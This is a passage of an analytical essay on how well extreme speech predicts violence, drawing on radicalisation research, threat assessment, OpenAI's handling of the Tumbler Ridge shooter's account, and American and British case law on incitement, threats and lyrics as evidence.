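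Their other survey evidence bears less directly on the gap between opinion and action. They developed a questionnaire that asks how willing people are to take legal action for a group and, separately, to break the law or use violence for it. The answers formed two distinct dimensions, and McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) still count this as support for the model in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*. But both sets of answers are statements of intention, so they support a distinction between activists and radicals without showing how many of either would do what they say.

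Some people also take part in violence without first holding extreme opinions. They may join a violent group to follow a friend, gain status or escape their troubles, and adopt its beliefs later. Others hold extreme opinions but have no opportunity to act on them. Humam al-Balawi, who blew himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan in 2009, had published fiery jihadist writing online for months. According to McCauley and Moskalenko, he did nothing more until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan.

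McCauley and Moskalenko acknowledge that some lone attackers are hard to fit into the model. Clayton Waagner, an opponent of abortion, shut down clinics across the United States with anthrax threats. He had no group to draw him in, and he decided to act while holding his stillborn granddaughter and thinking of aborted foetuses. Opinion and strong emotion seem to have been enough to move him to act. The political scientist Peter Neumann made a broader criticism in "The Trouble with Radicalization" (2013), arguing that researchers cannot explain political violence if they set aside the beliefs of the people who commit it.

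The 99 percent figure does not refute Neumann's argument, because a belief can raise the risk of violence even if most people who hold it never act. Smoking, for example, greatly raises the risk of lung cancer, though most smokers never get it. Suppose that 300 of a million adults commit political violence, that 50,000 think it justified, and that only half of the 300 come from that group. Then 150 of the 50,000 who think political violence justified commit it, compared with 150 of the other 950,000. More than 99 percent of the first group never act, but they are 19 times as likely to act as other people.

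### How well radical views predict radical acts

The best available estimate of the relationship between extreme opinions and violent acts comes from a 2021 paper by Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* combined 127 studies from 20 countries and defined radical attitudes as supporting or justifying violence in the name of a cause. The table compares these attitudes with some other factors.

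| Factor | Correlation with radical behaviour | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier imprisonment | 0.63 | 2 |
| Recent job loss | 0.37 | 2 |
| Criminal history | 0.35 | 4 |
| Radical attitudes | 0.30 | 11 |
| Low self-control | 0.28 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 0.19 | 7 |
| Education | −0.04 (not significant) | 13 |

A correlation of 0.30 is close to what Kraus found for attitudes in general. A standard conversion gives an odds ratio of about 3, so radical attitudes would roughly triple the odds of radical behaviour. A tripling is compatible with Wolfowicz and colleagues' statement that fewer than 1 percent of people with radical beliefs ever commit radical violence. If 1 in 10,000 people without such beliefs committed such violence, about 3 in 10,000 people with them would.

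The 11 results differ widely, and chance explains very little of the variation between them. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from 0.19 to 0.41. "Radical behaviour" includes lesser illegal acts as well as terrorism, so someone could have a high score without having tried to kill anybody. Most of the studies measured attitudes and behaviour at the same time, so some people may have adopted their views to justify what they had already done.

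Wolfowicz and colleagues found a stronger correlation, 0.48, between radical attitudes and radical intentions. *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, which reports a survey of 40 countries, notes that many researchers regard intentions as the last stage before action. But researchers usually learn about intentions from questionnaire answers, so the higher correlation mostly shows that people who endorse violence also tend to say they would take part in it.

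Which act the reader wants to predict also matters. *Risk of What and Why?* mapped which characteristics occur together in people susceptible to violent extremism. Extreme views clustered with preaching and radicalising others. Extremist action clustered with anger, earlier violence, other offending, and threatening or endorsing violence. An essay about a corrupt civilisation may therefore be a good sign that its author will keep promoting such views. A text that endorses violence is more worrying, particularly if the author has already hurt someone.

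Violent groups' writing may differ from other extremists' writing in more than the views it states. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a study by Peter Suedfeld and colleagues (2013) of the websites of 15 extremist groups. The terrorist groups' websites showed more concern with power and less complex thinking than those of groups that broke the law without attacking civilians. These law-breaking groups' websites differed little from those of legal activists. Fifteen groups are too few to support a test for individuals, and an individual's manifesto may be nothing like an organisation's website.

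### Making a threat and posing one

Threat assessors start with a particular person and try to determine whether he is moving towards an attack. The US Secret Service developed the practice to protect presidents. In *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations*, Fein and Vossekuil (2000) describe an anonymous letter from 1988 that ordered a presidential candidate to leave the race. The writer claimed to have taken a gun to a rally and stood within range of the candidate, and added, "I didn't shoot this time." This could easily have been a bluff, but the envelope also contained three photographs of the rally, apparently taken from within 100 feet of the candidate. The photographs were evidence that the writer, or someone he knew, had managed to get that close.

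Fein and Vossekuil studied all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. None of the 43 who carried out an attack had sent the target a direct threat beforehand. Fewer than a tenth of all 83 had threatened the target directly or told the police. But two-thirds had spoken or written in a way that suggested they were considering an attack, often to friends and relatives or in a diary.

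Fein and Vossekuil therefore distinguish making a threat from posing one. In a 1995 paper with Gwen Holden, published by the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, they point out that many people who make threats do not pose a threat, and that some people who pose a threat never make one. People make threats to frighten others, get attention or let off steam, while someone who wants to kill a senator has good reason not to warn him.

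Attackers' opinions of their targets were also a poor guide to whether they would attack. Few had purely political motives, and many wanted fame, revenge or an end to their own pain. One man charged with trying to kill a politician said he "would have voted for him" had he not been in jail on that charge at the time. Investigators searching his writings for hatred of the politician might have found nothing.

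Threat assessors use the word *leakage* for telling a third party about an intention to harm someone. The forensic psychologist Reid Meloy and colleagues (2012) included it in a list of eight warning behaviours:

| Warning behaviour | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack |
| Fixation | A growing preoccupation with a person or cause that damages the rest of someone's life |
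| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior for a cause or as a successor to earlier attackers |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, apparently to test one's ability |
| Energy burst | A sudden increase in activity related to the target |
| Leakage | Telling a third party about an intention to do harm |
| Last resort | Signs of desperation and of a belief that only violence is left |
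| Directly communicated threat | A threat made to the target or to the police |

Leakage and direct threats consist of words, and people often put last-resort thinking into words too. The other warning signs are mainly patterns of behaviour, which a text may reveal without stating any view. An essay praising earlier attackers might show identification with them, while a bare list of a school's entrances and lesson times might show that someone is on the pathway to an attack.

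### What a study of attackers leaves out

Fein and Vossekuil's figures show how often attackers revealed their thoughts. Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often other people make such remarks, which a study of only attackers and near-attackers cannot show. The two-thirds figure would give a likelihood ratio of about 33 if 2 percent of comparable people made such remarks, but only 1.3 if half of them did.

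Violent thoughts can be common among people who never attack anyone. McCauley and Moskalenko cite a survey in which as many as 91 percent of college students reported having had homicidal thoughts. Most presumably never wrote them down, and a passing fantasy is much less specific than a plan. But a sentence like "I wanted to kill him" in an attacker's diary may also appear in the diaries of many harmless people. Investigators search for the attacker's diary but not for theirs, and they read its ambiguous remarks knowing what he did.

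Police responses to threats can also distort the figures. Fein and Vossekuil suggest that prompt responses may have stopped many people who would otherwise have attacked. Those people would be missing from the 43, so direct threats could be a better sign of danger than the study suggests.

Studies of attackers can still disprove general claims. If people have killed without threatening their targets, the absence of a threat does not prove that someone is harmless. These studies can also show investigators which preparations to look for. But to find out which signs distinguish attackers, researchers have to compare them with non-attackers who share their views or have caused similar alarm.

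McCauley and Moskalenko describe a 2010 study in which Jamie Bartlett, Jonathan Birdwell and Michael King compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals from the same five countries. Both groups distrusted their governments and hated Western foreign policy, so a text expressing those views would have been weak evidence of which group its writer belonged to. The terrorists had a simpler understanding of Islam and loathed Western society and culture as well as Western governments. The radicals were more likely to have taken part in political protests, which suggests that a record of lawful activism is mildly reassuring.

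Meloy and colleagues (2014) compared nine German school shooters with 17 students who had caused concern but had not attacked anyone. Five warning behaviours were clearly more common among the shooters: pathway, fixation, identification, novel aggression and last resort. Leakage was not clearly more common. Harmless students often come to a school's attention because of alarming remarks, so such remarks may help a school decide whom to look at but do little to show which of those students is dangerous. With only nine shooters, the study could also have missed a real difference in leakage.

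### Looking for one person in 100,000

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 100,000 will carry out an attack. Sixty percent of attackers write a certain kind of text beforehand, and so does 1 percent of everyone else. The likelihood ratio is 60, much higher than for any essay discussed so far. In a population of ten million, the results would be:

| | Write the text | Do not write it | Total |
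|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
| *Total* | *100,059* | *9,899,941* | *10,000,000* |

A program that flagged every such text would pick out 100,059 people, of whom 60, or about 0.06 percent, would be attackers. It would miss another 40 attackers. At least half of the flagged people would be attackers only if no more than about six in every million harmless people wrote such a text.

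These numbers are a strong argument against punishing people as dangerous because of the text, since nearly all of them would never have attacked, but a much weaker argument against investigating them further. Suppose someone spends two hours on each flagged person, checking for weapons and signs of planning. If the check finds both in half of the flagged attackers and in one in a thousand of the others, about 130 people remain, 30 of them attackers. The probability that a person is an attacker has risen from 0.06 percent to 23 percent, and the checks have taken about 6,700 hours for each attacker found. That is roughly four years of one person's work, which many governments would consider reasonable for preventing a massacre.

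Even then, 100 of the 130 people are harmless. A probability of 23 percent could justify an interview, an offer of treatment or the temporary removal of a gun, but not a prison sentence for an attack that will probably never happen.

The two-hour check can also do harm. Wolfowicz and colleagues warn that tools with many false positives can stigmatise whole communities and undermine trust in the authorities. People who expect a visit from the police may also stop writing things down or asking for help, which would make text less useful as evidence. The check is therefore justified only if it is discreet and investigators are willing to drop the inquiry when they find nothing.

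### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the town's secondary school before shooting herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, had banned an account of hers eight months earlier.

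Little is public about what she wrote. The victims' lawyers claim that she spent several days discussing scenarios involving gun violence, according to CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). A person writing a thriller might discuss such scenarios for days, whereas actual planning would be evidence of preparation. Without the chats, outsiders cannot tell how far she presented the violence as something she meant to do.

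About a dozen OpenAI employees looked at the account's activity, and some wanted to contact the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, the law firm now suing the company. OpenAI decided that the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company also argued that reporting users too readily could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

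Requiring imminence makes sense if the aim is to keep the police away from people who are only fantasising. But it does not fit well with Fein and Vossekuil's finding that attackers develop their ideas over weeks, months or even years. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have correctly judged in June 2025 that no attack was imminent while seeing an early stage of one.

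Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that the company had made its criteria for referring accounts to the police more flexible. Reviewers now allow that a dangerous user may not mention a target, a method and a time, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer Van Rootselaar's first account to the police under the new criteria. She also promised a direct line to Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

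The new criteria should catch more people like her, but O'Leary still described the aim as identifying *imminent* violence. They will also catch more people who would never hurt anyone. O'Leary did not say how many accounts OpenAI flags or refers, so outsiders cannot estimate how many false alarms the change will produce. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. If one in 10,000 of 500 million users wrote something that met the criteria, OpenAI would have to refer 50,000 people.

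The police also had information that OpenAI apparently lacked. They had previously detained Van Rootselaar under British Columbia's Mental Health Act, and the lawsuits allege that the authorities had temporarily removed guns from her home. An officer who received the chats could have considered them alongside this information. This is the strongest reason to think OpenAI should have made the referral, and it holds even if the company did not know she would attack. The inquiry would have taken little effort because the police already knew who she was.

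The plaintiffs' Canadian lawyer, John Rice, called the attack "specific, predictable, and preventable" in a statement quoted by CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's leaders overruled a recommendation to tell the police in order to protect the company's reputation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for the failure to alert the police, but the company denies that the people who made the decision put safety second. Whether the attack was predictable depends partly on how many other users had written similar things and harmed nobody. Unlike courts that use chat logs as evidence of a known crime, OpenAI's reviewers had to assess the messages before the attack.

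The mother of a wounded 12-year-old first sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March. Her lawyers dropped that case and moved the litigation to California because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000 and often gives the parents of a dead child nothing. Victims and their families filed seven suits in federal court there in April. Those cases were still under way when staff and students who had been at the school filed another 30 on 2 September. Later in September, British Columbia itself sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

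## When courts and governments treat words as the offence

OpenAI's reviewers had to decide whether a user's messages justified a call to the police. Legislators can go further and make the words themselves a crime. Prosecutors then have to show only that the defendant said or wrote the words in the way the law forbids, without connecting them to another crime such as a robbery or a killing. American judges have been deciding for a century when a government may forbid speech, and their answers depend on what they think a call for violence shows about the person who makes it.

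### Communists and their books

In 1948, federal prosecutors charged the leaders of the American Communist Party under the Smith Act, a 1940 law against advocating the violent overthrow of the government. They accused the defendants of conspiring to organise a party that would teach and advocate revolution, but not of gathering weapons or planning an uprising. According to Justice William Douglas, the teaching came mainly from four books, including *The Communist Manifesto* and works by Lenin and Stalin. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two in *Dennis v. United States* (1951).

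Formally, the jury could convict only if it found that the defendants intended to overthrow the government "as speedily as circumstances would ..." and used language that would ordinarily incite people to act. People sometimes leave out these requirements and summarise the case as making it a crime to teach a doctrine. Douglas, who dissented, thought the requirement of intent made matters worse. He argued that a library could lend the four books and a professor could explain them to a class, but a believer could go to prison for teaching them, so the crime depended "not on what is taught but on who the teacher is".

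Chief Justice Fred Vinson also had to deal with the possibility that the defendants would never act. He adopted a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which courts ask whether the gravity of an evil, "discounted by its improbability", justifies restricting speech. If *G* is the gravity of the evil, *p* its probability and *C* the cost of the restriction, the natural reading is that a government may act when

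*G* × *p* > *C*

If a revolution would do a million units of harm and silencing its advocates would do 100, any probability of revolution above one in 10,000 is enough to justify silencing them. Vinson therefore denied that the government must wait "until the putsch is about to be executed", or show that the putsch would succeed.

This formula may be a reasonable way to decide whom to investigate, but not whom to imprison. If the predicted disaster is bad enough, the formula permits punishing people who would almost certainly never have caused it. Judges also have to guess the probability, and Douglas, who considered American Communists "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas", complained that the prosecution had offered no evidence of it.

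### From belief to action

In 1957, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the convictions of fourteen Californian Communists in *Yates v. United States*. The trial judge had thought it was enough that the defendants advocated forcible overthrow and intended to bring it about. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who wrote the main opinion, disagreed. He read the Smith Act as covering only people who urge others "to do something", now or later, and not those who urge them "merely to believe in something".

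Harlan then went through the evidence and found about half a dozen incidents that might count as calls to action, most of which had no connection with the defendants or had happened years too early. In hundreds of other passages, overthrow came up only in discussions of doctrine, which he described as "almost wholly lacking in probative value". The likelihood ratio for such passages is close to 1, because members of a Marxist party discuss the Marxist theory of revolution whether or not they are preparing a revolution. The justices ordered the acquittal of five defendants, two of them newspaper editors, and allowed prosecutors to retry the other nine.

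The U.S. Supreme Court's *Noto v. United States* (1961) is a harder test of the same distinction. John Noto, a party official in western New York, had said of a local reporter that one day they would be able to stand such a person against a wall and shoot him. Justice Harlan thought remarks like this proved no more than a "venomous or spiteful attitude". He was more troubled by a plan to get party members jobs in steelworks and other key industries. The plan was better evidence of preparation than the remark, because it might suggest that the leaders were preparing the way for sabotage. But it did not show that they were already urging anyone to commit sabotage, which prosecutors had to prove. Harlan added that the plan could help to show Noto's own purpose.

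### Brandenburg's three elements

In 1964, Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, invited a Cincinnati television reporter to a rally on a farm. The reporter's film shows hooded men, some armed, burning a cross. In a speech, Brandenburg complained that the government was suppressing white people and warned that "there might have to be some revengeance taken". An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison for advocating violence as a means of political reform.

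The justices unanimously reversed the conviction in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Under their test, which American courts still use, a state may punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking only if prosecutors prove three things:

- *Intent.* The speaker directs the words at producing lawless action.
- *Imminence.* The action is to follow at once or very soon.
- *Likelihood.* In the circumstances, the words will probably produce it.

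*Yates* had allowed punishment for urging people to act at some later date, so requiring imminence was a large change. The justices nevertheless said they had already followed this principle in *Dennis*. That is hard to believe, because Vinson's opinion in *Dennis* said the government did not have to wait until a putsch was about to begin.

To see how the elements work, imagine an animal-rights campaigner who ends a speech with "Burn Hartley's to the ground", referring to a slaughterhouse. She says the same words in three places.

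| Where she says it | Intent | Imminence | Likelihood | Can the state punish her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a library lecture on the ethics of arson | Possibly | No | No | No |
| At Hartley's gate, to angry followers holding petrol cans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At the same gate, playing an arsonist in a street play before an excitable crowd | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A jury could not tell these cases apart by her words, and would learn far more from the petrol cans and the playbill. The test also doesn't measure how dangerous she is, since the lecturer might be the most willing of the three to commit arson. At the gate, all three elements depend on the occasion. If her only listeners there had been two uninterested security guards, she would have had the intent but little chance of success, and the state could not punish her for incitement.

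Justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic argument for imminence in 1927, writing that if there is time to answer a bad argument, the remedy is more speech. The evidence on radicalisation supports him to some extent, because so few people who think violence is justified go on to commit it. But Brandeis was thinking of speakers and crowds. If five million people read an online manifesto over several years and one in a million acts on it, the author could expect five attacks, and might want them, even though none was imminent when he published. American law probably would not punish such an author, and it is fair to count this as a drawback of the rule.

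### What makes a threat a crime

A threat can harm the recipient as soon as she reads it. She may move house or stop going out, even if the writer would never attack her. The law therefore treats making the threat as the offence, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant would have carried it out. They do have to prove that the words were a threat, and judges have disagreed about whose understanding of the words should count.

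In 1966, 18-year-old Robert Watts told a small group at a rally in Washington that he would refuse to be drafted. If the army ever made him carry a rifle, he said, "the first man I want to get in my sights is L.B.J.", meaning President Lyndon Johnson. His listeners laughed. A jury convicted him of threatening the president, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Watts v. United States* (1969) because it considered the remark crude political exaggeration. The justices pointed to the setting, the "if" and the laughter. All three suggest that Watts could expect his audience to know he was not announcing a plan.

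Anthony Elonis posted violent verses on Facebook, in the style of rap lyrics, about killing his estranged wife and attacking a kindergarten, sometimes with a note that they were fictitious. His wife was terrified. The trial judge told jurors to ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that others would take the posts as threats. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough to convict him under the federal statute, because it would punish him for carelessness about how others would read his posts. The justices did not decide whether recklessness would be enough. An appeals court later upheld the conviction anyway, because it concluded that a properly instructed jury would have found that Elonis knew others would take his posts as threats.

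The U.S. Supreme Court answered the open question in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. She blocked him repeatedly, and each time he opened a new account. Some messages implied that he was watching her, and one told her to die. She became afraid to perform. Colorado prosecutors had to prove only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, and a jury convicted Counterman.

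The U.S. Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the First Amendment's protection of speech requires prosecutors in threat cases to prove at least recklessness. According to LegiSource's *U.S. Supreme Court Extends First Amendment Rights While Limiting Colorado Law* (2024), this means the speaker must be aware that others could take his words as threatening violence and send them anyway. Prosecutors do not have to prove that he wanted to frighten anyone.

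Justice Elena Kagan's reasons concerned people who never send a threat more than Counterman himself. According to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, the requirement is meant to prevent a chilling effect on lawful speech. Someone who could go to prison for misjudging his readers has a reason to keep even harmless angry opinions to himself. Requiring proof of intent, as in incitement cases, would give speakers more protection. Kagan thought incitement needed that stricter rule because it is so close to political dissent, but that applying the rule to threats would let too many knowing offenders go free.

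Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, argued in dissent that "nearly every category of unprotected speech" is already subject to an objective test (quoted in Legal Insurrection's *Supreme Court*, 2023). An objective test looks at context, so it would still protect a man like Watts. The victim is just as frightened whatever the sender was thinking. Barrett also warned that the new rule would help deluded senders who don't realise how they sound, cunning ones who claim not to, and those who leave no evidence of their thoughts.

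Barrett is right about the victim, but an objective test depends on jurors reading the words correctly. If they take a man's lyrics more literally because they think of them as rap, as readers did in some of the experiments on song lyrics, he can go to prison for their mistake. The recklessness rule offers limited protection, since prosecutors must also show that he saw the risk, but jurors will often infer what he saw from the same words. In Counterman's case, jurors could also consider the blocked accounts, which show that he knew the singer wanted him to stop, though not necessarily that he knew she was afraid of him.

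### Encouragement in Britain

In the United Kingdom, people can be convicted for publishing a statement recklessly, even if nobody has been threatened. Section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006, which Parliament passed after the London bombings of July 2005, makes it a crime to publish a statement that a reasonable person would be likely to understand as directly or indirectly encouraging terrorism. The publisher must intend to encourage members of the public to commit or prepare acts of terrorism, or be reckless about whether the statement will do so. Indirect encouragement includes glorifying terrorism in a way that suggests people should imitate it now. Prosecutors need not show that violence was imminent or likely, or that anyone was encouraged. The maximum sentence is 15 years. A publisher accused only of recklessness has a defence if it was clear at the time that the statement neither expressed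 his views nor had his endorsement, which should protect most journalists and novelists. The campaigner who gave the library lecture could still be prosecuted. Supporters of the offence argue that preachers and propagandists can draw people into violence without giving instructions. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected in 2005 that "glorification" was too vague and the legal definition of terrorism too broad. That definition covers violence against any government, so someone who praises an armed revolt against a dictator may be at risk. The strongest objection is that the law can punish people for a statement without any evidence that it made violence more likely.

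### An op-ed and a visa

Governments can also act against a writer without charging her with a crime. In March 2024, Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University in Massachusetts, wrote an opinion piece for the student newspaper with three other students. According to Mother Jones' *Immigration court blocks Trump from deporting pro-Palestine Tufts student* (2026), the piece criticised the university for ignoring student resolutions calling on it to acknowledge a genocide in Gaza and divest from Israel. A year later, the State Department revoked her visa. On 25 March 2025, masked immigration agents surrounded her near her home, and within a day they had taken her through New Hampshire and Vermont to a detention centre in Louisiana (Boston 25 News' *Rümeysa Öztürk, Tufts student detained by ICE, says she has returned*).

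The government claimed that she had "engaged in activities supporting Hamas" and that her conduct threatened American foreign policy by making the campus dangerous for Jewish students. A State Department memo cited the op-ed and an alleged connection with a campus group that the university had temporarily banned. Outlets with opposite politics agree that further evidence was lacking. The conservative Townhall's *Immigration Judge Blocks DHS Effort to Deport Student for Criticizing Israel* (2026) reports that the government produced no evidence that she had supported Hamas or threatened anyone, and the left-wing Common Dreams' *Judge Ends Öztürk Deportation Effort* describes the memo similarly.

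The op-ed is weak evidence of support for Hamas. Suppose one student in a hundred supported Hamas, and supporters were five times as likely as other students to sign such an article. Signing it would raise the probability that a student was a supporter from 1 percent to about 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but the government would need a much higher ratio to be confident. Plenty of people want a university to divest from Israel without supporting Hamas.

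The government's better argument is that it did not need to prove a crime. The Department of Homeland Security says a student visa is "a privilege, not a right", and officials who decide whom to admit to a country may reasonably act on suspicions that would never convince a jury. The government also has a precedent in *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952), in which the Supreme Court relied on *Dennis* to uphold the deportation of immigrants who had once been Communists. But Öztürk was already living lawfully in the United States, and the government locked her up for 45 days, which is much closer to punishing her than to refusing her entry at the border.

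A federal judge ordered her release in May 2025, citing significant constitutional concerns. In January 2026, an immigration judge, Roopal Patel, ended the deportation case because DHS had not shown that it could remove her. Patel's decision is not public, so it is unclear how much it depended on the op-ed. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, and the administration fired Patel in April while its appeal was pending, according to The Straits Times' *Pro-Palestinian Tufts University graduate targeted by Trump administration returns to Turkey*.

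A week later, Öztürk announced a settlement that ended all the proceedings. She finished her doctorate in February and has returned to Turkey. Vermont Public's *Rümeysa Öztürk settles with US government and returns to Turkey* (2026) quotes a letter in which a government lawyer accepts that she was in the country lawfully throughout and promises not to hold the cancelled student record against her. DHS said it was "glad to see Ozturk self-deported".

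Because the case ended in a settlement, the appeal courts never ruled on whether the government may detain a student over an op-ed. In August 2026, federal judge Noël Wise held in another case that deporting foreign students for their speech is unconstitutional (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*). The ruling covered the legal provisions that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had used, according to FIRE's *Federal court rules the statutes the Trump admin used*, but it has not ended the deportation cases. On 1 December, Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Immigration Judge Rules Trump Can Deport Scholar Badar Khan Suri*, reported that an immigration judge had cleared the way to deport a Georgetown University academic whom agents detained in 2025 over his pro-Palestinian posts.

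## Speech as evidence of intent, motive and character in criminal trials

Colorado prosecuted Billy Counterman for sending threatening messages, so the messages were the alleged crime. More often, prosecutors use a defendant's words to prove a different crime, such as murder, and the First Amendment then gives the defendant much less protection. For example, writing a song about selling drugs is legal, but prosecutors can still offer the lyrics as evidence if the songwriter is tried for selling drugs. The rules of evidence mainly determine whether the jury hears them.

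### Relevance, prejudice and character

Three of the Federal Rules of Evidence matter most here, and most state courts follow similar ones. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. In terms of Bayes' rule, any likelihood ratio other than 1 for such a fact is enough. *Art and Evidence* (Campbell and Blaisus, 2026), a guide for judges by a Philadelphia trial judge and his former intern, describes a case in which the evidence failed to meet even this low standard. Prosecutors wanted to show jurors a rap video by a man named Bey to prove that he knew about guns, but they had charged him only with possessing one, and his guilt on that charge did not depend on what he knew about them.

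Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice "substantially" outweighs its probative value. Nearly all of a prosecutor's evidence harms the defendant, so the harm has to be unfair, which usually means that the evidence could lead jurors to convict out of disgust or anger. The word "substantially" favours admission, so the jury hears the evidence when the danger and the probative value are about equal.

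Rule 404 bars prosecutors from using a person's character or other bad acts to argue that he acted in character on the day of the crime. They may use the same acts for other purposes, such as proving motive, intent, knowledge or identity. Suppose a florist is on trial for poisoning her business partner, and the police find a notebook in her desk. One page gives the fatal dose of the poison that killed him, and on another she has written, "I have always enjoyed hurting people." Prosecutors can use the first page to show that she knew how to do it, but they generally can't use the second to argue that she is cruel and therefore probably did it.

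Cruel people may well commit more murders than kind ones, so the second page is relevant under Rule 401. Judges exclude such evidence mainly because they expect jurors to give it too much weight, or to punish the defendant for being a bad person. The experiments on assigned essays support the first worry, since many readers inferred a writer's attitudes from words he had been told to write.

Lawyers can disguise an argument about character as one about motive or identity. When Georgia prosecutors tried a man named Baker for murder, they offered a rap video, recorded months before the killing, in which he danced and waved a gun. They said it would help identify him and show that he had access to guns. But in his closing argument, the prosecutor told jurors, "That's all they know, the gun violence." Georgia's highest court ordered a new trial in 2024 because the video mostly served to portray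 Baker as a violent man.

### Racial hatred in two cases

The U.S. Supreme Court has drawn a similar line under the First Amendment. *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) arose after a group of young black men discussed a scene from the film *Mississippi Burning* in which a white man beats a black boy. Todd Mitchell asked the others whether they felt "hyped up to move on some white people". When a 14-year-old white boy walked by, Mitchell pointed him out, and the group beat him so badly that he spent four days in a coma. A jury found that Mitchell had chosen the boy because of his race, which raised the maximum sentence from two years to seven, and the judge sentenced him to four.

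Mitchell argued that Wisconsin was punishing him for his opinions. The justices unanimously disagreed, holding that prosecutors may use speech to prove motive, intent or an element of a crime. They also thought it far-fetched that people would suppress bigoted opinions for fear that prosecutors would use them as evidence if they someday committed a crime. Mitchell's own words were strong evidence because he spoke them to the attackers, minutes before the attack, about the kind of person they attacked.

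David Dawson escaped from a Delaware prison in 1986 and murdered a woman in her home. At his sentencing, prosecutors read jurors a statement that the Aryan Brotherhood was a white racist prison gang from California and that gangs of the same name existed in Delaware. Dawson belonged to one of the Delaware gangs. The jury sentenced him to death. In *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992), the US Supreme Court ruled eight to one that using this evidence was unconstitutional because it proved only his abstract beliefs. Dawson's victim was white, so racism did not explain the murder, and the statement did not describe what the Delaware gang did.

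Chief Justice William Rehnquist added that membership of an organisation could help to show that a murderer would be dangerous in future if, for example, the organisation endorsed killing an identifiable group of people. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented, thought jurors could already infer from Dawson's membership of a prison gang that he had broken prison rules, and he may have been right about most prison gangs. But the prosecutors had originally planned to call an expert on the gang, who could have told the jurors if this gang was violent.

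### How closely the words fit the crime

Most disputes over a defendant's writing are about how closely it matches the crime. The cases below are ordered roughly from the closest match to the weakest.

| Case | Charge | What the defendant wrote or performed | What the appeal judges decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Greene* (Kentucky, 2006) | Murdering his wife | A rap about cutting his wife's neck, filmed days after he did so | The jury could see it |
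| *Foster* (federal, 1991) | Drug trafficking | A verse in drug dealers' slang | The jury could hear it as evidence of knowledge |
| *Skinner* (New Jersey, 2014) | Attempted murder | Violent verses, many written long before the shooting | The jury should not have heard them |
| *Brooks* (Mississippi, 2005) | Murder with a meat fork | Lyrics about murder with a gun | They were irrelevant |

Dennis Greene admitted killing his wife but said that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance. A few days after the killing, he filmed himself rapping, "B–––– made me mad, and I had to take her life," and gave his own name in the song. The rap described his state of mind, and it matched the killing so closely that hardly anyone could think he was playing a character.

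Drug agents arrested Foster at Chicago's Union Station with a suitcase that held a kilogram of cocaine, a large can of the drug PCP and a notebook. The notebook contained a verse he had written, which included the words "I'm the biggest Dope Dealer and I serve all over town." Foster said the suitcase was not his and that he didn't know what was in it. The trial judge told jurors that the verse could not prove he was the biggest dealer in town, or a dealer at all, but that it could help to show what he knew. The appeal judges agreed, and compared this use of the verse to using *The Godfather* to show that its author, Mario Puzo, knew how a crime family worked, rather than that he ran one.

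Foster's verse was therefore used as evidence of what he knew. Such evidence is useful only if innocent people would be less likely to produce it. If 40 percent of couriers who know they are carrying drugs could have written such a verse, but only 10 percent of couriers who were tricked could have, the likelihood ratio is 4. If popular songs have taught the slang to enough tricked couriers that 30 percent of them could have written the verse, the ratio falls to about 1.3. Rap was far more popular by 2024, when a federal judge in New York rejected the reasoning in *Foster* and held that general knowledge of the drug trade does not connect a song with a particular crime.

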